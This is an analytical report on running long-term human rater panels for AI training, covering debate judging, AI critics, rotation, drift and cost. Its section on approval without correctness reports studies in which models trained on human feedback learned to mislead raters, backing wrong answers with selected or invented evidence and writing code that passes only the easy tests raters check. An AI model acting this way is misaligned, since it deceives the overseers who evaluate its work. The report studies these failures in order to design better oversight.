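Accuracy alone makes the judges look better than they were. Michael and colleagues asked for probabilities and scored each judge by

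S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Someone who says 50% at once and stops scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but the averages for human consultancy and both AI settings were between −1.16 and −1.24, so these judges would have done better by declaring themselves undecided at the start. Long sessions cost them points, and so did confident mistakes. A judge who gives the correct answer only 5% loses 4.3 points.

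Neither of the two story experiments isolated the effect of serving longer as a judge. Judges with months of feedback were right 84% of the time and those with no feedback 88%, but the two experiments used different debaters and questions. In the trial batches that Khan and colleagues ran before their main test, accuracy in debates without questions from the judge ranged from 86% to 92%, but the researchers kept changing the set-up, so we cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of those changes.

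Individual records are also hard to interpret. The two best judges in the 2023 study were right in all of the 36 human debates they judged between them. If each judged 18, a judge with an 84% chance of being right in each debate would have a perfect record about 4% of the time. With 19 judges, one or even two such records could be luck.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that judges who reported more experience or familiarity were not reliably more accurate. But reporting familiarity with a task is different from training on it with feedback, so practice with truthful feedback might still improve accuracy.

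Pooling verdicts helped more than anything Khan and colleagues tried with individual judges. When they combined several judges' verdicts on the same question, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Six judges with independent errors, each right 88% of the time, would reach about 98.6% by majority vote with ties broken at random. The best result is close to that, so shared errors seem to have had little effect. The researchers leave open whether pooling averaged out the judges' mistakes or the debaters' weak performances, and only the first would be reassuring about a panel.

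### Judges with prior beliefs

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptical ones, though the smaller figure was not statistically significant. The judges' accuracy before and after each session suggests that debate does not work three times as well on people with mainstream views, despite the gap between these figures.

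| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points, but consultancy made the mainstream judges worse and the sceptical ones better. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of sceptical judges. Sceptics may be more used to resisting confident advisers, but a direct test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two methods was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

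This suggests that a panel's mix of members matters most when they hear only one side. A panel that lost its sceptics might give much the same verdicts on debates but be easier for a single persuasive system to mislead. The judges served only briefly, so the experiment cannot show whether this would last.

A more recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. Very confident verdicts were more reliable than the rest. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the test of that rise gave a p-value of 1.0, which is no evidence of a real effect. Debate can therefore help judges substantially without making them dependable, since more than two in five verdicts were still wrong after the main debates.

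### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In the story experiments, debaters had a text that judges could not see. A panel will more often be able to see the work but find it too hard to evaluate, as with a long program. Khan and colleagues tested this case by having GPT-4 debate before a weaker model that had the same information, and found no improvement.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the same problem with newer systems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using only AI models as judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the solver defended its own solution without a critic.

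The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no measurable difference in the other two. Where it helped, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, mainly by stopping judges from approving wrong ones. That error does the most harm in training because it rewards bad work.

For a pairing to succeed, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always did some checking of their own. In one failed pairing, the researchers reviewed a set of the judge's correct verdicts and found that it had checked the solution for itself in 67–82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16–31% of those reached with one, because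 it had started to summarise the critic instead.

The study had only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so it cannot show which condition matters more. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic alone. When a critic is honest and competent, then, the judge adds little to its accuracy. A human judge would therefore be worth paying for mainly where the critic might be mistaken or dishonest, but no critic in these experiments was instructed to deceive.

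Elasky and colleagues suggest testing both conditions before relying on a critic, and a panel organiser could do the same with people. Panel members would first judge a set of programs alone, and the organiser would compare their accuracy with the critic's. They would then judge new programs with the critic's comments, some of them false, while the organiser recorded whether they ran the critic's counterexamples or accepted them without running them. The test is more useful with a standing panel, because the organiser can then give critics only to members who check the critics' comments.

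There is little direct evidence that AI critics help people. Leike reported that people who looked for bugs in code with a critic did better on average than people without one, but the difference could have been noise. They were not allowed to run the code, so they could not easily check what the critic told them.

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. In another experiment that Leike described, researchers trained one model to convince a small AI checker of correct solutions to school mathematics problems, and a second to convince it of wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became more accurate at judging the first model's work. When researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate. A rater can therefore seem to get worse because the model's writing has changed, and an organiser would not fix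 that by dismissing the rater.

### Training against the same people

Debate experiments usually test judges on a fixed set of arguments. Judging is harder during training because the system changes in response to the judges' verdicts. In the story-writing experiment by Ye and Benton, story quality began to fall because the model had learned to produce what its grader wrongly rewarded.

A fixed panel may be easier to over-optimize against, because training can exploit only errors that repeat. If most members trust any claim with a quotation attached, the reward model will learn that quotations score well, and the system will learn to supply them, genuine or not. The same members will repeat this error in every round, while new raters might not make it.

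Suppose 45% of the public always prefer a wrong answer with an invented quotation to a plain correct one, and everyone else always prefers the correct one. Over many rounds, a changing crowd gives the wrong answer about 45% of the votes, so the reward model scores it 0.20 below the correct answer. But if 12 members of a fixed panel of 20 happen to prefer the wrong answer, it gets 60% of the votes in every round, and the reward model scores it 0.41 above the correct one.

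Training magnifies this difference. Suppose the system initially gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, and the penalty for straying from the starting model has a strength of 0.1, as in an earlier example. Training on the crowd's votes reduces wrong answers to about 3%, while training on the panel's votes raises them to about 94%.

If an organiser picks 20 people at random, the chance that more than half of them fall for this trick is about 25%. With 100 people it is 13%, and with 400 it is 2%. Hiring more people therefore reduces part of the danger. Long service adds to the danger if members' errors become correlated over time, because a large panel then behaves like a small one. Using new raters each time offers no protection if the weakness is common. For example, if 60% of the public trust invented quotations, most new raters will too.

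Khan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from AI judges. They found that choosing the most persuasive arguments had a greater effect when the same model chose and judged them. In debates, this made the judge more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained most from better arguments. In consultancies, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. Tailoring arguments to a known judge can therefore make that judge more or less accurate, depending on whether an opponent answers them.

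Two details weaken the comparison. The alternative model used to choose arguments strongly favoured whichever answer came first, so it may simply have chosen badly. Persuasive debaters also improved the accuracy of judges whose preferences had played no part in choosing the arguments, which suggests that different judges respond to many of the same things. Nobody appears to have compared how quickly systems learn to mislead their raters when trained on a fixed human panel versus a changing crowd.

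Because a panel's membership is permanent, an organiser who discovers the weakness can also do what isn't possible with a crowd: debrief the members, show them the answers they got wrong and test them again on new ones. If three of the 12 learn to check quotations, the wrong answer's share of the vote falls from 60% to 45%, and training on the new votes eliminates that answer. But the organiser has to collect those new votes and discard the old ones, because a reward model trained on the old votes keeps the mistake.

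Reminders seem well suited to preventing some errors. In the 2023 study, a quarter of the mistaken verdicts in human debates came from judges who stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. Another 8% came from judges who changed their minds and stopped immediately. Michael and colleagues point out that requiring one more round would prevent both kinds of error. A reminder may help less with the 38% of mistaken verdicts in which the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

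An organiser could include the same lesson in the instructions for a changing crowd, but could not retest the same people a month later to see whether it lasted. Debriefing may also lead members who have just learned about invented quotations to distrust genuine ones, and if they all do, the panel has replaced one shared error with another. Above all, debriefing requires someone to know that the panel was wrong, which is difficult if nobody can check the work.

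### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far training on human approval can make approval diverge from correctness. They trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, then had people judge the models' work from before and after training.

The programming experiment shows most clearly how training can exploit raters' checking habits. Wen and colleagues observed that students typically checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. After the model was trained, the share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. Their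 error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones, and its code had become more difficult to read.

For the story questions, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Wen and colleagues trained one model with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, and another with a reward model built for this task.

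| Model trained for | Rise in approval | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |

These models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Correctness again hardly improved.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found serious problems with the story experiments. They explain in a forum post of the same title that the software had cut the stories to 482 tokens (word fragments) during training, about a tenth of their average length, so in most cases the model could not have found the right answer. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could score an argument only on whether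 it sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of its answers.

They then repaired the experiment that used general preferences by giving both models the full stories, using a newer model that could read them, and having it reason before answering. This time correctness rose substantially along with the reward. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, correctness was much lower, though it no longer fell during training. The missing text therefore explains much of the original failure, and the newer model or the added reasoning probably explains some of the rest.

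The repair covers only one of the three experiments, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat any of the tests with people. They found that the software had also cut short about 30% of the programming problems, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the result on those problems. Replying in the forum post, the original researchers defended the design, saying that many companies cut long texts during training and that a reward model without the story imitates a person who has no time to read it.

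That defence is reasonable for the reward model but less so for the model that wrote the answers. That model had no access to the evidence and so had nothing to gain from honesty, which means the experiment provides little evidence about systems that could have told the truth. The programming result is better evidence that training can lead a model to exploit a checker's habits. But the researchers wrote the habit into the reward by hand, so the experiment does not show how quickly a reward model would learn it from a panel's ratings.

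Chandna and colleagues accept that the underlying risk is real. They say that products have already learned to mislead people through training on feedback from users, as distinct from paid annotators. Panel members are paid annotators, and the panel's organiser can decide how much time and which documents they get. The repaired experiment suggests that access to the source protects against misleading answers, but no experiment has shown that long service does.

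### A panel's role beside AI graders

If raters often can't tell whether an answer is right, a developer has little reason to ask them to judge the correctness of every answer. A panel can still decide what a good answer should be like. Members can judge how much detail a worried parent needs, or whether a warning sounds condescending, without being better at medicine than the model. They can write and test the rubric that an AI grader applies, while a pharmacist checks the dosage.

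Stable groups may also form standards that nobody gave them. Michael and colleagues did not tell their judges to punish lies, but the judges usually voted against a debater they caught in an obvious one. The norm seems sensible, but in 8% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had been caught saying something false. It would help to write such rules down, so that the panel can discuss exceptions and an AI grader can apply them.

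A panel can also check AI graders on samples of their work, but disagreement between the two is not the same as the grader's error rate. Suppose the grader is wrong on a fraction e of answers and the panel on a fraction h. If each answer is either acceptable or not, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on a fraction

d = e(1 − h) + h(1 − e)

If a grader is wrong on 5% of answers and a panel is wrong on 10%, they disagree on 14% of answers, and the panel is wrong in most of these cases. An organiser who knows the panel's error rate, h, can calculate the grader's error rate, e, from the disagreement rate, d, using e = (d − h)/(1 − 2h).

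The calculation fails if the panel and the grader misjudge the same answers. Suppose the panel misjudges every answer that the grader misjudges, plus another 5% of all answers. They will then disagree on only that 5%, and the grader will be right every time. A developer who retrained the grader to match the panel would make the grader less accurate.

Leike recommends planting flaws to estimate h where nobody has an answer key. Someone damages an answer of unknown quality, for example by adding a bug to a program. The damaged version is very probably worse, so the organiser can test whether raters prefer the original without knowing how good the original was. Leike warns that it is hard to make planted flaws look natural. A panel that catches 90% of them may catch a much smaller share of a model's own errors, and members who see planted flaws for months may learn to recognise their style.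 Leike also proposes training AI models to introduce subtle and serious flaws, which would at least vary the test.

Finally, a panel can judge the cases on which AI graders disagree. These are few enough that members have time to read both sides' arguments and the source documents. Members should also be free to say that they cannot tell. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts on debates in which the judge was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. If a panel did equally well on 500 disputed answers, it would settle 325 with about 20 mistakes and pass the other 175 to specialists.

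The panel would also need a random sample of the answers on which the AI graders agreed. If there were 9,500 of these and the graders were wrong about 2% of them, 190 errors would never reach the panel as disputes. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten of these errors, and the members would have to recognise them without a grader's objection as a guide.

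## Panel designs that limit conditioning, drift and homogenization

An organiser can limit all three problems, but every remedy has a drawback, and several make another of the problems worse. Much of the evidence again comes from surveys, because survey organisations devised many of these methods.

| Remedy | Problem it limits | Main cost | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in overlapping groups | Conditioning from long service | New identity checks and training | Experienced raters leave |
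| Refreshment sample | Attrition | Recruitment | Newcomers may resemble those who stayed |
| Fresh comparison group | Shared drift and homogenization | A second set of ratings | Inexperience can look like disagreement |
| Limits on tasks per person | Fatigue, and dominance by a few raters | More people to recruit | The best raters do less |
| Longer gaps and varied topics | Conditioning from repetition | Slower work | Less practice at each task |
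| Anchor items | Unnoticed drift | Ratings that add no training data | Members may memorize them |
| Independent rating before discussion | Convergence | Two rounds of rating | Confused raters get help later |
| Stable pay and a right to dissent | Attrition and pressure to conform | Pay for idle time | Careless raters are harder to dismiss |

### Rotation and refreshment

In a rotating panel, members serve overlapping fixed terms, so the panel always includes both newcomers and veterans. The General Social Survey fully adopted this design in 2010. NORC, which runs the survey, planned for each round from then on to start one four-year panel, continue another and finish a third.

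A fixed term limits how much conditioning a member can accumulate but does not prevent it. The Current Population Survey rotates its households, yet the measured unemployment rate still depends on how long they have taken part. The clearer benefit of rotation is that organisers can measure conditioning. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* explains that each new group can serve as a refreshment sample for the older ones, as long as every group is selected at random and asked the same questions.

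Replacing the people who leave does not by itself remove the bias. Research cited in the same paper confirms that substitutes tend to resemble people who respond more than people who don't. Newcomers are more useful as evidence about who left. The researchers simulated 10,000 panel members, some of whom dropped out for reasons related to answers they never gave, and 5,000 newcomers. The true strength of the link between people's first and second answers was 0.70. A standard correction, which assumes that recorded information explains why people leave, put it at 0.84, while a model that also used the newcomers' answers recovered 0.70. However, the researchers had generated the data to suit that model, and the model would not fully correct the bias if leaving depended on a particular combination of the two answers.

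Organisers can also direct recruitment towards the groups most likely to drop out. In *The Spanish Political Attitudes Panel (12 waves)*, these were younger and less educated people, and the researchers argue that quotas in the refreshment samples can partly make up for their loss. People who drop out of the Spanish panel may rejoin it. A returning rater would already know the task, but the organiser should repeat the face check in case someone else is now using the account.

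### A standing core and a fresh comparison group

Newcomers who join a panel soon start learning its habits, so people outside the panel provide a cleaner comparison with its long-term members. Each quarter, an organiser can pay new outsiders to rate a random sample of the panel's items, while the long-term members supply most of the ratings.

If outsiders re-rate one item in ten, the number of ratings rises by 10%. Some of these items should have known answers, to show how much of any disagreement comes from the outsiders' inexperience.

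A study at IBM suggests that a closely managed core may need outsiders for variety, which is another reason to keep two groups. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) followed two teams for about a year as they wrote difficult conversations for testing chatbots that answer from documents. One team worked inside the company, spoke directly with the researchers and earned an hourly wage. The other worked for an outside vendor, received instructions through an intermediary and had financial incentives for each task. The in-house team wrote better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. The researchers did not assign people to the teams at random, and the teams differed in pay as well as contact, so the study can't show which difference mattered.

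### Task limits, gaps and varied topics

A cap on tasks per rater stops a few fast workers from supplying most of the data. Speed alone is a poor basis for setting the cap. In the Setswana project, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but haste did not explain the students' disagreements. A better cap would be the point in a session where accuracy on test items starts to fall.

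Halpern-Manners compared gaps of a month and a year between surveys in an experiment that began with 7,654 members of an internet panel. Each first answered two questions chosen at random from four, which asked whether they had ever been arrested, used marijuana, stolen something cheap or driven drunk. In the second survey, they answered all four. After a month, people who had already seen the theft question were 4.5 percentage points more likely to admit to theft than people who had not, and the difference for drunk driving was 5.6 points. After a year, both differences were less than one point.

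The theft result and the contrast between the two gaps were significant only at the 10% level, so they are moderate evidence that longer gaps help. Halpern-Manners thinks the first interview jogged people's memories, so the conditioning may have made their later answers more accurate.

The evidence for varying the topics comes from *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency* (Cornesse, Blom and colleagues, 2023), which used a German panel whose members normally took a survey every other month. In 2020 the researchers randomly assigned 5,598 members to an extra weekly survey about the pandemic for 16 weeks and kept 799 on the normal schedule. They then compared the two groups' answers in the regular surveys over about a year and a half.

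Cornesse and colleagues found significant differences in 21 of 112 comparisons, when about six would be expected by chance. After adjusting for the number of tests and for members' characteristics, they found five. Four were about COVID-19, the subject of the weekly surveys, and the fifth was about feelings of depression. People who took the weekly surveys felt less personally threatened by the disease (by 0.81 points on an 11-point scale) but reported more general concern about it (by 0.22 points on a four-point scale).

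Extra surveys therefore had little effect on answers about other subjects. This supports giving raters a mix of tasks, although they then have more instructions to learn and less practice with each task. The experiment provides less support for longer gaps, because none of the five effects appeared during the weekly surveys or immediately afterwards, and one appeared more than a year later. All the members had received at least ten survey invitations before the experiment began, so it could not detect conditioning that had already happened.

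### Anchor items that members do not memorize

An organiser can repeat anchor items across the panel without repeating them to the same person. Suppose there are 800 anchor pairs, and each quarter every member rates 40 chosen at random from those they have not yet seen. Over two years, a member rates 320 different pairs. With 1,200 members, the panel produces 48,000 anchor ratings a quarter. If each member gives 450 ratings a quarter, including anchors, then anchors make up about 9% of them.

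This design measures the panel's drift precisely but gives only a rough estimate of each member's drift. If a member rates 40 pairs, the margin of error for how often they choose the longer answer is about 15 percentage points. The organiser also can't measure members' self-consistency, because nobody sees the same pair twice.

Members may still tell each other about memorable pairs, so the organiser should periodically retire some anchors. Using the old and new anchors together for one quarter would show how their ratings compare, so the record of drift could continue.

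### Independent ratings before discussion

A rater who sees someone else's judgment first may simply accept it. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested this with raters who mark errors in translations. The raters revised a set of existing marks to which the researchers had secretly added false ones. On average, they removed most of the false marks, but a minority often left them unchanged. Revision still seemed to improve quality overall, since it raised agreement between two separate groups of raters.

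A panel can benefit from revision without losing independent judgments if members rate each item privately, discuss it, and then have the chance to change their ratings. The organiser keeps both sets. The private ratings show how varied the panel is, and the revised ones may be more accurate where there is a right answer. Because this takes two rounds, it makes most sense for disputed items. On questions of taste, a developer who wants to know what people like should train on the private ratings.

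### Stable pay and a right to dissent

Bonuses and regular contact may keep people on a panel. Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel® Sample Representativeness & Related Topics* (2025) describes a US panel whose members take about three surveys a month on varied subjects. In 2023 the company added regular check-ins, random bonuses and bonuses for long service. It reports that members completed more surveys and fewer left. Ipsos has an interest in this result. The figures also don't show which changes worked, because the company introduced them as part of the same effort.

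Bonuses for long service also conflict with rotation if they lead members to expect a permanent place. An organiser could instead pay for completing a fixed term and guarantee a minimum number of hours within it.

Under a right to dissent, the organiser could dismiss members for failing items with known answers or for contradicting themselves, but not for disagreeing with the majority about taste. This rule would prevent the process described earlier, in which regular dismissals shrink a 30% minority to 3% within a year, but nobody appears to have tested it.

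Repeating some pairs without telling panel members can help distinguish a dissenter from a careless rater. Suppose a dissenter repeats 85% of their judgments when shown the same pairs again, while someone clicking at random repeats 50%. A rule that requires at least 27 matches out of 40 repeats would keep more than 99% of such dissenters and only about 2% of random clickers. But members may start to recognise the repeats, and someone who pastes answers from a consistent chatbot would pass.

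### Choosing between remedies that conflict

The amount of skill lost by rotating raters depends on the task. In the image-labelling jobs that Hata and colleagues studied, accuracy stayed almost level for months, so replacing experienced workers would have lost little skill. More would be lost where raters learn from results that arrive late, such as whether a software repair kept working.

Frequent rotation may even increase some kinds of conditioning, because it keeps the panel full of newcomers, who may react more strongly than experienced members to their first questions on a subject. When Halpern-Manners looked only at people who had belonged to the panel for six months or less, the effects after one month rose to 11 points for theft and 17.5 points for drunk driving. These figures are imprecise because the group had only 404 people.

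Calibration meetings limit drift by reminding raters of a common standard, but they also tend to make raters' judgments more alike. An organiser can reduce this problem by replacing the usual question, "which is better?", with two questions and calibrating raters on only one. For example, raters could calibrate on whether a medical answer follows the written rules on accuracy, and judge without calibration whether it sounds condescending.

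### A panel of 1,200 in eight groups

Suppose a panel has 1,200 members in eight groups of 150. Each quarter, the longest-serving group retires and a new one joins, so members serve for two years and the organiser verifies and trains 600 new members a year.

Some members will leave early. If 5% of each group leave every quarter, a group of 150 will have about 105 members in its last quarter, and the whole panel will have about 1,010. To keep the panel at 1,200, the organiser has to recruit about 178 people each quarter instead of 150. Real losses could be higher or lower. NORC's *GSS Panel Data Release Notes* (2011) report that of 2,000 people selected for re-interview after the 2006 General Social Survey, 1,536 took part in 2008 and 1,276 in 2010.

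The table shows which quarter of service each group is in during three successive quarters.

| Group joined in | Quarter 8 | Quarter 9 | Quarter 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 8th | Retired | Retired |
| Quarter 2 | 7th | 8th | Retired |
| Quarter 3 | 6th | 7th | 8th |
| Quarter 4 | 5th | 6th | 7th |
| Quarter 5 | 4th | 5th | 6th |
| Quarter 6 | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| Quarter 7 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
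| Quarter 8 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Quarter 9 | Not yet recruited | 1st | 2nd |
| Quarter 10 | Not yet recruited | Not yet recruited | 1st |

The organiser can compare ratings in three ways. Reading down a column compares groups in the same quarter, so changes in the world or in the AI system's outputs can't explain a difference. However, the groups differ in both tenure and recruitment cohort (when they joined). Reading along a row follows one cohort as tenure and calendar time both increase. Reading diagonally compares groups with the same tenure, such as each new group in its first quarter, but both the calendar quarter and the cohort change.

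### Why tenure, time and cohort cannot all be estimated

Each comparison leaves two explanations mixed together, and combining the comparisons does not fully separate them. The reason is that any two of the quantities determine the third:

tenure = current quarter − joining quarter + 1

Suppose a new group joins each quarter, and every group starts at 70% accuracy and gains one percentage point per quarter. Practice alone could explain these figures. They would also appear if practice had no effect, the test items became one point easier each quarter, and each new group was one point less able than the last. Each new group would still start at 70% because its lower ability would cancel out the easier items.

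The problem is general. Suppose a model predicts accuracy from a starting level plus a steady effect for each of the three:

accuracy = level + a × tenure + b × current quarter + c × joining quarter

If an analyst adds any number k to a, subtracts k from b and adds k to c, every prediction changes by k × (tenure − current quarter + joining quarter). The expression in brackets always equals 1, so lowering the level by k restores the original predictions. Every value of k therefore fits the data equally well, and collecting more data will not show which value is right.

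Only steady trends have this problem. If accuracy falls suddenly in all eight groups in the quarter when the instructions change, steady learning or a gradual change in recruits can't explain it.

The organiser needs information from outside the ratings to separate the steady trends. Drawing each quarter's test items at random from one fixed pool keeps their average difficulty the same, so easier items can't explain a trend. Recruiting every group in the same way makes cohort differences less likely, but the mix of applicants may still change when other employers raise pay.

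### How the three-wave method handles attrition

Even within one group of recruits, early departures can look like learning. Suppose 30 of a group's 150 recruits leave after their first quarter, and these 30 are right 60% of the time while the other 120 are right 75% of the time. The group's average accuracy rises from 72% in the first quarter to 75% in the second, although nobody has improved.

The method that Halpern-Manners used on the General Social Survey removes this effect. For quarter 9, the organiser would compare the group in its second quarter only with newcomers who are still on the panel in quarter 10. In the example, both groups would then average 75%, so the apparent improvement would disappear.

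To compare members in their eighth quarter with newcomers who will also last that long, the organiser has to wait seven more quarters to see which newcomers stay. This comparison also assumes that successive groups are alike and lose the same kinds of people.

Halpern-Manners partly tested that assumption with 19 questions that neither group had seen. The groups differed significantly on one, about what chance would produce, and on none after correction for multiple testing. A rater panel could run the same check with a type of task that is new to everyone. A difference on that task would suggest that the groups differ in ability or general experience, not just in practice at their usual task.

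Without such assumptions, attrition quickly makes the comparison useless. Das and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no answer, the range of possible conditioning effects can be as wide as the share of people who left divided by the share who stayed. With 5% gone after one quarter, the range is at most about five percentage points wide, but with 30% gone after seven quarters, it can be 43 points wide.

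The groups are also fairly small. If each group has 150 people who each rate 50 items with known answers, and the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.05, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about four percentage points. Combining data from several quarters would make it possible to detect smaller gaps.

### An experiment to test long service

A randomised trial could separate the effect of tenure from those of cohort and calendar time. An organiser would recruit and verify everyone at once, then randomly assign half to start work immediately and half to wait a year. The waiting group would get a small retainer but no rating tasks. After a year, it would receive the normal training, and both groups would rate the same new items in the same weeks. The groups would then differ in how long they had served, but not in when they were recruited or tested.

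Items with known answers would show whether long service improves accuracy. They would also show whether long-serving raters have become more likely to make the same mistakes as each other, which would reduce the effective number of raters.

Anchor items would measure drift. The long-service group would rate half of them at the start and all of them at the end, while the waiting group would rate them only at the end. If the long-service group differed from the waiting group only on the anchors it had seen before, memory would be the likely cause. If it differed on all of them, its standard would probably have changed.

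To check representation, the organiser would ask a random sample of the public a set of questions about taste and measure how far each group's answers were from the sample's. Random error adds to both distances, so the groups should be the same size.

The number of ratings needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For a difference d between two proportions near p, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each group needs about

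n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

Telling 73% accuracy from 70% (p = 0.70, d = 0.03) takes about 3,660 ratings per group (n). This assumes that the ratings are independent, but ratings from the same person tend to be similar. If each rater gives m ratings with a correlation of ρ, the organiser has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 50 ratings per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each group needs about 12,600 ratings from about 253 raters.

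Asking each person for more ratings does little to reduce the number of raters needed. Even with 200 ratings per person, each group would need about 200 raters. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 2,280 raters per group.

Contact between raters could further increase the number of raters needed. If the long-service raters work in teams of 25, and ratings by different members of a team have a correlation of just 0.01, each group would need about 690 raters instead of 253. The trial should use many separate teams, because a single large chat channel would make the whole long-service group behave like one team.

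People will also drop out. If 5% leave each quarter, each group needs to start with about 311 people for 253 to remain after a year. Recruiting extra people replaces the missing ratings but does not remove the bias from departures, so the organiser should pay those who quit to return for the final test. Comparing everyone originally assigned to each group would then measure the effect of long service without the effect of departures. Separately comparing only those who stayed would show the quality a developer would get from the remaining panel.

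No public trial appears to have randomly assigned AI raters to long or delayed service, though a company may have run one privately. The German experiment by Cornesse and colleagues comes closest, but its members answered surveys, and the comparison group had also served for years. Pew's experiment also used existing panel members, randomly varying how often they answered questions about news. Rosenthal and colleagues followed real annotation work for a year without random assignment, and Markiewicz and colleagues followed 25 annotators without a comparison group that started later.

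### What a usable label costs

A label is one rating, and it is usable here if it comes from a real, attentive person working unaided and is not part of a test. The cost of each usable label is

(pay + checks and training per label + pay for waiting)/(share not spent on tests × share usable)

The prices and shares in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the comparison works. Each comparison takes two minutes. Panel members give 450 ratings a quarter. With 5% leaving each quarter, they stay for 6.7 quarters on average.

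| | Changing crowd | Standing panel | Paid experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per label | $0.40 | $0.70 | $4.00 |
| Checks and training per person | $5 | $120 | $140 |
| Labels per person | 50 | 3,000 | 200 |
| Checks and training per label | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.70 |
| Pay for waiting, per label | $0 | $0.07 | $0 |
| Share spent on tests | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Usable share of the rest | 70% | 95% | 98% |
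| Cost per usable label | $0.79 | $0.95 | $5.33 |

Under these assumptions, the crowd is slightly cheaper than the panel, but the panel becomes cheaper if fewer than about 59% of the crowd's labels are usable. It is plausible that the panel would be cheaper, since panels that recruit their own members cost the least per adequate response in Gordon's study of survey platforms.

Rotation adds little to the cost if terms are long. Cutting the term from two years to one quarter would raise the panel's cost per usable label from $0.95 to $1.21. With two-year terms, the loss of retiring members' skill is a bigger drawback than the expense of rotation, but the table doesn't include it.

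The table also leaves out errors that raters share, which could matter more than anything in it. Suppose a developer collects 20 usable labels on each item, and the correlation between different raters' errors is 0.05 in the panel and 0.01 in the crowd. The panel's 20 labels would be worth about 10 independent ones and the crowd's about 17. Each independent label would then cost about $1.85 from the panel and $0.94 from the crowd. Nobody has measured these correlations in preference raters, so a developer can't yet know which source is cheaper. The trial could measure them, and paying raters $0.70 a label for its final test would cost only about $17,700.

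### When a crowd or experts would serve better

A changing crowd is better than a panel for a small, one-off job. Verifying and training 1,200 people at $120 each would cost $144,000, or about $29 per label if a developer needed only 5,000 labels. A crowd also suits questions about first impressions, such as whether a new user understands a chatbot's warning, because panel members have seen too many warnings to answer as new users would.

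An expert is a better choice than a panel when most raters lack the knowledge to judge. Suppose panel members are right 60% of the time on a difficult programming question and make independent errors. A majority vote of 21 members would be right about 83% of the time and cost about $20, while one expert who is right 90% of the time would cost $5.33. The vote would be even less accurate if many members shared a misconception.

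A standing panel is most justified when a developer needs the same kind of judgment for years and has to know whether a change in the ratings comes from the AI system or from the raters. The eight-group design would require the developer to keep paying for anchors, test items and new recruits even in quarters when nothing seemed wrong.
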